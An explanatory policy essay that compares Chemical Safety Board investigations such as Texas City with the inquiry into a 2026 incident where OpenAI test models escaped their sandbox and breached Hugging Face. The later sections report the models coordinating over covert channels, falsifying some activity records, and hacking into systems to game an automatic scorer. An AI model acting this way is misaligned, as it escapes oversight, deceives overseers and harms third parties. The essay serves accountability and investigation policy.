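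The bar on using the board's conclusions applies to suits for damages, and the statutory paragraph does not mention prosecutions or government fines. The bar also covers only those conclusions, so an injured worker's lawyer can still demand the same maintenance records from the company and question the same witnesses. The paragraph does not guarantee witnesses confidentiality. It makes records the board obtains available to the EPA, the Labor Department (which includes OSHA), Congress and the public, except for information that would help a company's competitors. A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA has much better protection than a refinery operator who talks to the CSB. The operator's main protection is that the investigators cannot punish anyone.

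Congress kept the board separate from the regulators partly to encourage witnesses to talk. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, Congress also wanted investigations that could review how well the regulations and their enforcement work, which regulators can't easily do themselves. For the same reason, no other agency may review the board's reports before publication, and no court may review them afterwards.

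### From the first call to the published report

The CSB first has to decide which accidents to investigate. It had an authorised staff of 49 and a budget of $14.4 million in fiscal 2023, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *FY24 Congressional Budget Justification*. It has investigated roughly 180 accidents since 1998, or six or seven a year, while companies now report about a hundred a year. The statute requires the board to investigate any accident that kills or seriously injures a member of the public, or that could have killed or injured several members of the public. A staff of this size cannot investigate every such accident, so the board mostly chooses those that did great harm or seem likely to yield new lessons for other plants.

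Investigators usually travel to the site within a day or two. They reached Texas City the morning after the explosion. They first try to preserve evidence by asking the company to leave damaged equipment in place and to copy the readings from its control computers. They also try to interview people before memories fade or witnesses discuss what they saw. At Texas City they conducted 370 interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

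Investigators of an AI accident would also need to work quickly. Logs are easy to copy, but companies often delete them on a schedule, and a developer may retrain or retire the model involved. The federal guidance of October 2026 calls for developers to preserve evidence, but compliance is voluntary.

The next step is testing. Because laboratories can cut open a failed valve only once, the investigators, the company and other agencies normally agree on a test plan beforehand and watch the work together. The investigators then build a timeline and a logic tree, which is like the fault trees in a hazard analysis except that they can cross out any branch the evidence contradicts. They work backwards until they reach root causes, which are the failings in management, design or regulation whose correction would prevent similar accidents.

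The staff then draft a report. They may discuss it with the company, workers, unions and other authorities, but only the board members vote on it, either in writing or at a public meeting. The CSB turns many of its cases into short animated films, which reach people who wouldn't read a 335-page report. One film, about a fatal release of hydrogen chloride in Tennessee, had more than 230,000 views in six days, according to Chemical Processing's *Chemical Safety Board*.

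The U.S. Chemical Safety Board says an investigation usually takes six to eighteen months. Its report on an August 2025 explosion at U.S. Steel's Clairton plant in Pennsylvania, which killed two workers, took a year. The Texas City report took two years and the West report nearly three. In December 2023 the board cleared a longstanding backlog of unfinished cases, some from as far back as 2016. The board's *FY 2025 Performance Accountability Report* (2026) counts 22 final reports in the three years under its current leadership, more than in any previous three-year period.

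The board sometimes publishes findings before its final report. In May 2026 a tank at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, failed and released about 900,000 gallons of caustic liquid, killing 11 people. Three months later the board still did not know the cause, but it published what it had found so far. *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (Rush, 2026) reports that a contractor had inspected the tank ten months before the failure, found its wall thinner than the safe minimum, and classed it as "not fit for continued service" unless corrected. The company had neither repaired the tank nor taken it out of use. Other owners of old tanks could act on that information at once.

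### How the tower at Texas City overflowed

On 23 March 2005, after a month of maintenance, workers at Texas City were restarting a unit that made ingredients for high-octane petrol. The unit included a 170-foot tower that separated lighter liquids from heavier ones. In its 2007 report, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that operators had pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours while the valve that should have let liquid out was closed. The tower normally held six or seven feet of liquid. Just after 1 p.m. it held 158 feet, but the control room display showed 7.9 feet.

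The level instrument covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower and worked by sensing how strongly the liquid buoyed up a hanging part. Once the liquid covered that part completely, the reading depended on the liquid's density, which falls as the liquid warms. The displayed level therefore drifted slowly downwards while the tower filled. A separate alarm should have sounded at just under eight feet but didn't. The operator's screen showed how much liquid was leaving the unit, but not how much was going in.

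BP's investigators found that the operators made things worse when they finally opened the outlet valve, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion*. The hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger, which warmed the incoming liquid. Some of the incoming liquid turned to vapour and pushed the liquid above it over the top of the tower. That liquid ran into a pipe that led down to three relief valves, and the pressure forced them open for six minutes.

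The valves emptied into a blowdown drum with a 113-foot stack open to the air. The drum was too small, and liquid shot out of the stack. EHS Today's *CSB* (2007) reports the CSB's calculation that about 7,600 gallons, nearly enough to fill a tanker truck, escaped in just under two minutes. The most likely ignition source was a diesel pickup idling about 25 feet from the drum.

The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180. Those who died were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum. Nobody had told them to leave. The trailers gave no protection, and one CSB investigator said a person is more likely to be hurt inside a trailer, which can shatter, than standing in the open.

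### The warnings before the explosion

A flare would have prevented the disaster or made it much smaller, but the drum and stack were a 1950s design that didn't have one. In 1992 OSHA cited a similar drum and stack as unsafe. Amoco, which then owned the refinery, argued that the design met industry standards, and OSHA withdrew the citation as part of a settlement. Amoco replaced the drum in 1997 with similar equipment. BP merged with Amoco and took over the refinery in 1999. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting the system to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option.

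The accident followed eight serious releases of flammable material from the same stack in earlier years. Operators had also overfilled the tower during most earlier restarts. Neither Amoco nor BP investigated these events, though OSHA's rules probably required them to investigate some of the releases as near misses. Managers also knew before the restart that ended in the accident that the level instrument was faulty.

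The CSB traced many of these problems to spending cuts. After the merger, BP's executives ordered a 25% cut in fixed costs. BP's own 2002 study found that capital spending at Texas City had fallen by 84% between 1992 and 2000, and that the refinery's poor condition was "clearly linked" to lower spending on maintenance. The refinery had cut its central training staff from 28 people to eight. The operators on duty in March 2005 had probably been working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. Total maintenance spending did rise by a third in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase went to dealing with breakdowns. In late 2004 executives asked for another 25% cut, and the refinery's manager got less than half of it restored.

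BP didn't ignore safety, but it mostly measured the wrong kind. Half of the staff bonus depended on costs and a tenth on safety, and the only safety measure was the rate of ordinary injuries. That rate was excellent. Other figures were getting worse:

| Measure at Texas City | 2002 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Process safety actions completed on time | 95% | 79% |
| Leaks and other escapes from equipment | 399 | 607 |

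The refinery's process safety manager said that the first figure had fallen since 2003, when managers stopped using it to calculate bonuses. Executives considered stepping in at Texas City but didn't, because the injury rate had improved. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating a low rate of offensive chatbot answers as evidence that its agents will stay inside their test environments.

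Consultants who surveyed more than a thousand people at the refinery in late 2004 found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The refinery's own safety plan for 2005 included a warning that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months. On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

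### What BP, the CSB and the Baker panel each found

| | BP's inquiry | CSB | Baker panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final report | December 2005 | March 2007 | January 2007 |
| Investigators | A team set up by BP | Federal staff and outside specialists | Eleven outside experts, paid for by BP |
| Subject | The accident and the refinery | The accident, BP's management up to London, and OSHA | Safety management and culture at all five of BP's US refineries |
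| Main limit | Did not name budget decisions as root causes | Could not punish anyone or order changes | Charter ruled out blame and the accident's root causes |

BP's report was candid for a company facing lawsuits, and Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the CSB, called it a "sober look in the mirror". It listed four critical factors: the overfilled tower, the failure to follow the start-up procedure, the trailers and the blowdown drum. It also said that BP could have connected the tower to a flare in 1995, 1997 or 2002. EHS Today's *BP* (2005) quotes the report's description of a workplace "lacking of trust, motivation and a sense of purpose", where managers had no early warning of problems.

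BP still emphasized that operators and supervisors had broken the rules. The CSB focused more on why their actions had seemed reasonable at the time. It found problems that firing the operators would not have corrected: they were tired, their screen hid the imbalance, nobody had assigned the second control room operator that a staffing study recommended, and the written procedure had been out of date for so long that people were used to departing from it.

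The CSB also traced the causes to executives and to the regulator, OSHA. It found that none of BP's directors was responsible for checking the company's programmes for preventing major accidents. It criticised OSHA for concentrating on workplaces with high injury rates, which was much the same mistake as BP's, and for having too few inspectors who understood complex plants. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 wilful violations but did not fully inspect the refinery's other 29 units.

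The investigators even differed about how much liquid had escaped. BP estimated that about 50 barrels, or 2,100 gallons, had formed the vapour cloud, less than a third of the CSB's figure for the liquid that left the stack. The two figures may not refer to quite the same thing, but an independent estimate is clearly useful alongside a company's own.

BP disputed the CSB's conclusions about cost-cutting. The evidence that cuts had left the refinery in bad condition is strong, since much of it comes from BP's own studies. It is harder to show that a particular cut caused the explosion. The missing flare is the clearest case. The CSB found that cost had discouraged managers from installing one, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. The Baker panel was more cautious. It found that BP had not always provided enough money for safety, but it could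 not tell whether the company had ever deliberately withheld money to save costs.

In August 2005, while its own investigation was still under way, the CSB urgently recommended that BP commission an independent review of the company's safety culture. BP agreed and appointed the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by James Baker, a former secretary of state. Its members included a union safety expert, a former CSB member and Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method. The panel visited the refineries, surveyed the workforce, interviewed managers and sent in technical consultants.

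The panel found a lack of discipline and a tolerance of serious departures from safe practice at every refinery, not only Texas City. Some refineries were much better than others, and at Cherry Point, in Washington state, workers and managers trusted each other. But BP combined the refineries' results as it passed them up the company, so senior managers could not easily see which refinery was in trouble. One of the panel's ten recommendations was that BP hire an independent monitor to report to its directors every year for at least five years.

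Even an investigation this thorough does not guarantee lasting change. In September 2022, a release of naphtha, a flammable liquid, caused a fire that killed two workers at BP's refinery near Toledo, one of the five refineries the panel had reviewed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) links that accident to Texas City.

### Other agencies, reluctant companies and borrowed expertise

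Several agencies often want the same evidence for different purposes. OSHA normally has six months to issue citations, so it tends to finish long before the CSB. Six months after the Texas City explosion, BP agreed to pay OSHA $21 million, then the agency's largest fine. A BP subsidiary later pleaded guilty to a Clean Air Act crime and paid another $50 million. The CSB did not help set either penalty, and BP gave it documents and interviews voluntarily.

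Criminal investigations can cause more trouble, because witnesses may refuse to talk and the police may control the site. At West, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) held the site for weeks, and the CSB complained that the ATF had kept CSB investigators out and disturbed the evidence. The CSB never established what started the fire. The ATF announced in May 2016 that someone had set it deliberately, but years later prosecutors had charged nobody.

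Some companies have fought the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in court. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, its owner, Transocean, refused to comply with some of the CSB's subpoenas. It argued, among other things, that the accident was a marine oil spill, which the CSB's statute leaves to the National Transportation Safety Board. A federal appeals court ruled for the CSB in 2014. By then at least seven other official, academic and company inquiries had investigated the disaster, and the CSB mostly confined itself to what they had not covered. It published its last volumes in 2016, six years after the explosion.

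A second dispute is more relevant to AI because it was about a near miss. In February 2015 an explosion at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, threw a large piece of equipment within five feet of tanks holding tens of thousands of pounds of hydrofluoric acid. The company withheld some documents about the acid unit, arguing that the CSB had no right to investigate the tanks because no acid had escaped. The board published its report in 2017 without the documents, and an appeals court did not uphold its demands for them until 2019. A law that lets an investigator examine AI "incidents" should therefore say that the term includes near misses.

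Investigators depend on a company even when it cooperates, because its engineers know the plant best and its computers hold most of the records. The CSB reduced this dependence at Texas City by running its own tests and hiring specialists in blast damage, distillation and human error. The National Transportation Safety Board has a more formal solution, which is to let manufacturers and airlines help establish the facts of a crash but keep them out of the analysis.

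A chemist can analyse a sample of chlorine in any good laboratory, but the model involved in an AI incident and the software needed to run it may exist only on the developer's computers. An investigator would need a legal right to have that exact version of the model preserved and to run tests on it. The developer's staff would be available to explain the system but would not write the conclusions.

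### Whether a regulator could do the work

The White House has proposed closing the CSB. The administration said that the board "duplicates substantial capabilities" at the EPA and OSHA and that its work belongs in agencies that can issue regulations, according to a budget document quoted in Truthout's *Trump Shutters Federal Agency That Investigates Industrial Chemical Explosions*. Jordan Barab, a former senior OSHA official, called this justification "a lie".

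A regulator has more staff than an independent investigator, already knows the industry, and can turn a finding into a rule or an order without persuading another agency. Some of their work overlaps. After the Clairton explosion, OSHA found U.S. Steel's procedures and training for flushing gas valves inadequate and fined the company $118,214. Raby (2026) reports in *Federal safety agency issues final report into 2025 blast that killed 2* that the CSB's main recommendation was for the company to write a procedure for the same job. The CSB also pointed out that the valve was more than 70 years old and made of cast iron, a brittle material that many safety publications ban or warn against for such gases.

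A regulator can also find the deeper causes of an accident, so a separate body isn't the only way to get a good report. Britain's Health and Safety Executive both regulates and prosecutes. After a series of accidents at BP's refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, it concluded that the company had put too much emphasis on short-term costs and that its decentralised management got in the way of preventing major accidents. The CSB reached very similar conclusions about Texas City a few years later.

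OSHA would probably not have published the CSB's chapter about OSHA, which preceded the agency's new refinery inspections. After West, the CSB also criticised OSHA and the EPA for leaving ammonium nitrate off their lists, and either agency was unlikely to criticise itself for that. Regulators also tend to ask which rule a company has broken, and some of the most dangerous things at Texas City broke no clear rule. For example, industry guidance allowed companies to put trailers near hazardous units.

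Independent investigations also delay action less than their length suggests. The CSB asked for what became the Baker panel five months after the explosion. Two months later it called for new guidance on trailers, which the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's standards body, agreed to write. The conclusions that took two years were mostly about executives, budgets and the regulator, the subjects that a company or an agency investigating itself is most likely to leave out.

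Regulators could reasonably handle routine AI incidents, since no separate board could investigate them all. The case for an independent investigator is stronger after a major accident. The authorities that enforce SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act can all seek or impose penalties, so a developer's engineers would have good reason to be guarded with them. These authorities are also new, and the first serious accident would probably raise questions about their own rules and staffing.

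A full-time board might have too little to do at first and would struggle to keep good people. A small permanent staff that could call in outside experts, as BP did for the Baker panel, would be cheaper. But BP chose to cooperate with the panel, and an AI developer might not, so experts investigating an AI accident would need the CSB's legal powers to enter sites, question witnesses and demand records.

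## How the Hugging Face breach was investigated

In July 2026, without being told to, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform stores and shares AI models and data. AI has no counterpart to the CSB, so OpenAI investigated itself and invited two outside groups to study how the models had behaved. Those groups worked quickly and learned a lot, but OpenAI's terms did not let them examine the decisions its staff had made. Officials who can demand evidence about those decisions started investigating later and have published few findings.

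### The intrusion and the search for its source

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure how well two models could find and exploit software flaws. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, and the other was a research prototype that the company says it never meant to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models got into parts of the production systems that Hugging Face's customers rely on between 11 and 13 July. In May, and again in late June and early July, OpenAI had recorded models communicating without permission, reaching the internet and taking over an internal system.

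Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model powered them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its network. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the models had saved. OpenAI told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and on 20 July the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July. For a week after stopping the attack, Hugging Face had not known who was behind it.

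### Which governments had to be told

SB 53 was in force, but California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the law, said the breach did not require one. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

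The main reason is that nobody was hurt. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* reports that legislators weakened the bill's duty to report hacking so that it applied only when there was physical harm. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a second reason, that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. But that exclusion is part of the trigger for models that deceive their developer and covers only tests designed to bring out the deception, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

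Some of the models falsified parts of their own activity records, so a lawyer could argue that the deception trigger applied. That argument would probably fail, because the law also requires the deception to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the models' behavior only rarely seemed aimed at deceiving humans. California's reading of its law is therefore defensible, which is a good reason to change the law.

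OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief that cites a European Commission video. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Whether an incident is reportable could depend on whether it involves a model on sale, because most of the EU's duties apply only when there is one. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model on sale, accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument that it had no duty to report the breach to the EU.

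Two other OpenAI incidents suggest that companies are still unsure what the EU reporting duty requires. The AI Office knew about the first and was in touch with OpenAI, but the company had sent no formal report, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). In the second, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages. OpenAI filed a report, but the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The spokesperson added that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company intends to take. OpenAI says the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to Reuters reporting cited by PYMNTS.

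### Who investigated, and on whose terms

| Investigator | Who set the scope | Access | Power to compel evidence | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Its own staff, systems and records | Only over its own staff | Statement on 21 July, conference talk on 5 August, 37-page report on 26 August |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Its own systems, and what OpenAI shared | None | Disclosure on 16 July and a later technical timeline |
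| CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company | OpenAI and its lawyers | OpenAI's evidence about both companies' networks | None | No separate report |
| METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI set the dates; the two sides agreed on seven questions | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, nine researchers | None | 91-page report on 26 August |
| Senate subcommittee | Its chairman, Josh Hawley | OpenAI's answers to written questions | Subpoena | Its questions |
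| Federal Trade Commission | The commission | Documents it demands | Subpoena | No findings yet |
| State attorneys general | Each attorney general | Records that OpenAI must keep or hand over | Subpoena under state law | Letters, announcements and a Florida court filing |
| EU AI Office | The AI Office | OpenAI's replies to its requests | Requests backed by fines | No findings yet |

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, by Dubach, reports that the two companies cooperated closely and that outside forensic specialists also helped Hugging Face. OpenAI's lawyers retained CrowdStrike to assist them. This is normal after a breach, and it often lets a company claim legal privilege over the consultant's work and keep it from the public. CrowdStrike checked some of OpenAI's main findings, but outsiders can't tell whether it disagreed with any. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's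 board oversaw OpenAI's review.

In a post on 28 July, METR proposed how outsiders might investigate such incidents. The next day, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, agreed terms with OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out these terms unusually openly. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The seven questions covered which models took part, their instructions, what they did and why, whether they concealed it, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. The investigators agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the damage went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate.

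The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI to run their analysis. METR also depends on good relations with developers. It acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. CSB investigators don't need an invitation, so they don't face this pressure.

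Officials became involved in August, when fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, 4 August). California's attorney general has since served a subpoena, and the attorneys general of Alabama, Montana and Florida have opened their own inquiries.

Republican Senator Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless that testing continued after the company had detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). Other senators made separate demands (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according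 to CBS News.

The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The requests cover security, external evaluation and monitoring, subjects that METR and Redwood had mostly agreed to avoid. The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Formal proceedings could begin this month.

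In early November, nearly everything the public knew about the breach still came from OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR and Redwood, according to *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). The official inquiries may reveal more, but their main purpose is to decide whether someone broke the law, and none has a duty like the CSB's to publish the cause.

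### What a CSB investigation would have added

CSB staff can be on site the day after an accident, whereas METR and Redwood started nine days after OpenAI linked its models to the breach. The delay did little harm, because OpenAI had kept most of the records. OpenAI's ability to refuse an investigation mattered far more, because it meant the company could bargain over what the investigators would examine.

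Preserving evidence went fairly well. OpenAI copied the messages that the models had sent each other and locked the prototype away. It also wiped and rebuilt compromised machines, which is a sensible way to contain an attack but can destroy evidence that nobody has copied. No official had a say in what to keep until the attorneys general wrote two weeks later.

Unlike a corroded valve, an AI model under investigation may be able to edit the evidence. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the messages, the models had enough access to change or delete them. METR thinks it unlikely that they did. It also found that the models had deliberately falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts, apparently always as small experiments. METR estimates that the transcripts still captured slightly over 90% of the relevant activity.

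The investigation fell further short in its interviews. The CSB conducted 370 interviews at Texas City, while METR and Redwood spoke in some depth with nine researchers, mostly about the models' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the data. They had no mandate to ask who had let the tests continue after the earlier warnings, or what that person knew. Nguyen and colleagues point out that OpenAI has since fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. An investigator with the CSB's powers could have questioned all three and their managers under oath.

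METR and Redwood also couldn't run the prototype, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, and an update to its first statement said it had deactivated and encrypted the model (OpenAI, 2026). That was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the model would do something worse in other conditions. An official investigator could have asked for supervised tests on machines with no outside connection.

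OpenAI also ran some tests of its own. It says models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. It also says its new monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both claims matter to anyone deciding whether OpenAI's products and future tests are safe. METR and Redwood did not check either claim, because OpenAI's report was outside their scope.

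The two reports describe well what the models did but only partly explain why. METR found that many of the tasks in the test were unintentionally impossible, and that models given these tasks looked hardest for ways to cheat. OpenAI added that models already had an unauthorised way to communicate while the prototype was in training. The CSB would have kept tracing the causes back until it reached management. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led it to act sooner, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. It hasn't explained who weighed those signals against the downsides of stopping the tests.

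OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report before publication, whereas no other agency may review a CSB report in advance. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from the cuts flagged in the report. One flagged cut concerns how OpenAI trained and used the prototype. That may well be a trade secret, but other developers would need this kind of information to avoid training a similar model.

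### The case for the voluntary inquiry

METR and Redwood published their report 44 days after the attack ended. The CSB usually takes six to eighteen months, and frontier developers may release several new models in that time. A thorough report published in early 2028 on the July models would be of limited use to someone designing a test in autumn 2026.

The report also went well beyond OpenAI's first account, which in July described models trying to obtain the answers to their test from Hugging Face. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, had joined a long exchange of messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Other developers can use these findings to look for impossible tasks in their own tests and check whether agents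 that should be isolated can reach each other.

OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on site and about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators described the limits of this material, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much larger set. They had assumed that a recurring name in the messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it belonged to an agent. METR calls the exercise an "excellent precedent". Unlike when ExxonMobil withheld records from the CSB, no court had to rule on whether the investigators were entitled to the documents.

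On LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, a comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that the investigators had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the transcripts. The commenter argued that this method would have failed if the models really had been conspiring. METR itself says it caught the model making mistakes, including missing a large amount of data, and can't rule out that the model gave a misleading picture. The investigators needed some AI model because people could not have read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days. Hugging Face had used open-source models for its own reconstruction, and an investigator could run one on the developer's premises to check at least a sample of the results.

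The strongest objection is that the next company may not cooperate. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, another LessWrong piece, argues that the public knows about OpenAI's internal failures only because the models happened to attack an outside company. This is slightly unfair, since OpenAI had disclosed a different escape the day before it announced this one. But Hugging Face had already published by then, so it would have been risky for OpenAI to stay silent. A developer whose models damaged only its own systems would be under much less pressure to invite outsiders to investigate.

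### "Rogue" models and management decisions

Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the models "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned". They argue that a model's output results from human decisions about its goals, access and safeguards. Presenting the breach as the act of an unpredictable machine makes it seem unforeseeable, which helps the company's defence. They want investigators to treat the breach as a conventional failure of safeguards and to start with what managers knew and did.

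Their main evidence is a sequence of 64 days, which they draw mostly from OpenAI's own report:

- On 26 May, an internal team saw a model using the internet without permission. The tests continued.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm and staff traced it to a test. The staff on call advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary.
- On 5 July, staff found that models had taken over an internal system. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.
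- OpenAI linked its models to the breach on 20 July but didn't report shutting down the prototype and related models until 23 July, and found one more version still running on 29 July.

Most of this sequence holds up, although Nguyen and colleagues overstate the June warning. They describe 1,200 agents exchanging 70,000 messages in June, but METR's figures are for a channel that the models set up on 8 July. OpenAI also stopped the test in question by 20 July, so it ran tests despite the warnings for nearer 55 days than 64. Even with these corrections, staff had found a serious compromise and restarted similar tests two days later. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't know at the time how significant the models' communication was. That is a management failure much like the one at BP, where information about danger didn't reach senior managers.

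They go too far in treating the models' behaviour as a distraction. The people who restarted the tests had repaired the weakness they knew about, and the models then found another. An investigator has to understand how persistently models look for such weaknesses, and how they share what they find, before judging whether the repairs were reasonable. At Texas City, the CSB explained both why the tower overflowed and why managers had tolerated a faulty instrument. METR and Redwood did work comparable to the first explanation. No one has done the equivalent of the second, which the outside investigators did not attempt because of OpenAI's terms.

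The word "rogue" has also had less influence on officials than Nguyen and colleagues fear. Hawley's complaint was about the company's decision to keep testing, and the AI Office is asking about security and monitoring. Both can pursue these subjects without deciding whether a model can have intentions.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, which researches AI governance, published its brief three weeks after the two reports. It argues that current rules don't reliably ensure that companies report such incidents, that independent investigators examine them, or that other developers learn from them. The breach is a useful test of each of the brief's seven recommendations.

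1. Make companies report near misses. OpenAI found the compromised internal system on 5 July. A 72-hour deadline would have produced a report by 8 July, three days before the models got into Hugging Face. SB 53's normal 15 days would have allowed OpenAI to wait until 20 July. A regulator might not have acted within three days, but the duty to describe the problem to an outsider might have made OpenAI hesitate before restarting the tests.
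2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The breach happened during an evaluation, and most of the agents ran on a model that was never for sale.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU's rules don't require one even after a reportable incident. An investigator appointed by law could have set its own dates and included the warnings in May.
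4. Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer. This would have saved Hugging Face a week of uncertainty. A label on the agents' traffic might not have been enough, because they worked partly through other companies' services. Developers could also agree to search their logs promptly when a victim asks.
5. Specify which data developers must keep. The transcripts that METR and Redwood received had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them all in the time available. The investigators had to estimate them. Requiring developers to record the time of every action would be cheap and would make the next investigation much easier.
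6. Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports. OpenAI published a detailed account of its failures and now faces inquiries on two continents, some of which rely on that account. Other developers will have noticed. Even so, a safe harbour should not cover the decision to restart the tests.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry. OpenAI's report includes a plan covering security, monitoring, training and incident response. Some of its promises are specific enough to check. For example, if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. But apart from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, nobody yet has the job of finding out whether they do.

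## Getting recommendations adopted and keeping the investigator independent

No public body checks whether OpenAI makes the repairs it promised, but the CSB follows up on its recommendations after a chemical accident and publishes what became of each, although it can't make anyone follow them. It also depends on the president and Congress. One president has repeatedly tried to close it, and Congress sets its budget a year at a time. An AI investigator would probably face both problems.

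### How the board follows up

Each Chemical Safety Board (CSB) report ends with recommendations to named recipients, such as the company, a trade association, a union or a regulator. Only the EPA and the Labor Department (for OSHA) have a legal duty to answer. Under the Clean Air Act, they have 180 days to state in writing whether they will start a rulemaking or issue orders, and they must give reasons if they decline or do only part of what the board asked. According to the CSB's *What are CSB recommendations?*, the board can rate a recipient's response as unacceptable if the recipient hasn't replied after 270 days.

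The board's staff assess each reply, and its members vote on a status. The figures below, for January 2017, come from the Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Statistics*:

| Status | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Open, awaiting response or evaluation | No substantive reply, or the board hasn't judged it yet | 120 |
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient has a satisfactory plan and a timetable | 52 |
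| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient refused or stayed silent, but might still be persuaded | 17 |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient did what the board asked | 501 |
| Closed, acceptable alternative action | The recipient achieved the same aim another way | 8 |
| Closed, exceeds recommended action | The recipient did more than the board asked | 14 |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient refused or stayed silent, and the board gave up | 23 |
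| Closed, no longer applicable | For example, the plant has shut for good | 44 |
| Closed, reconsidered or superseded | The board accepted an objection or replaced the recommendation | 9 |

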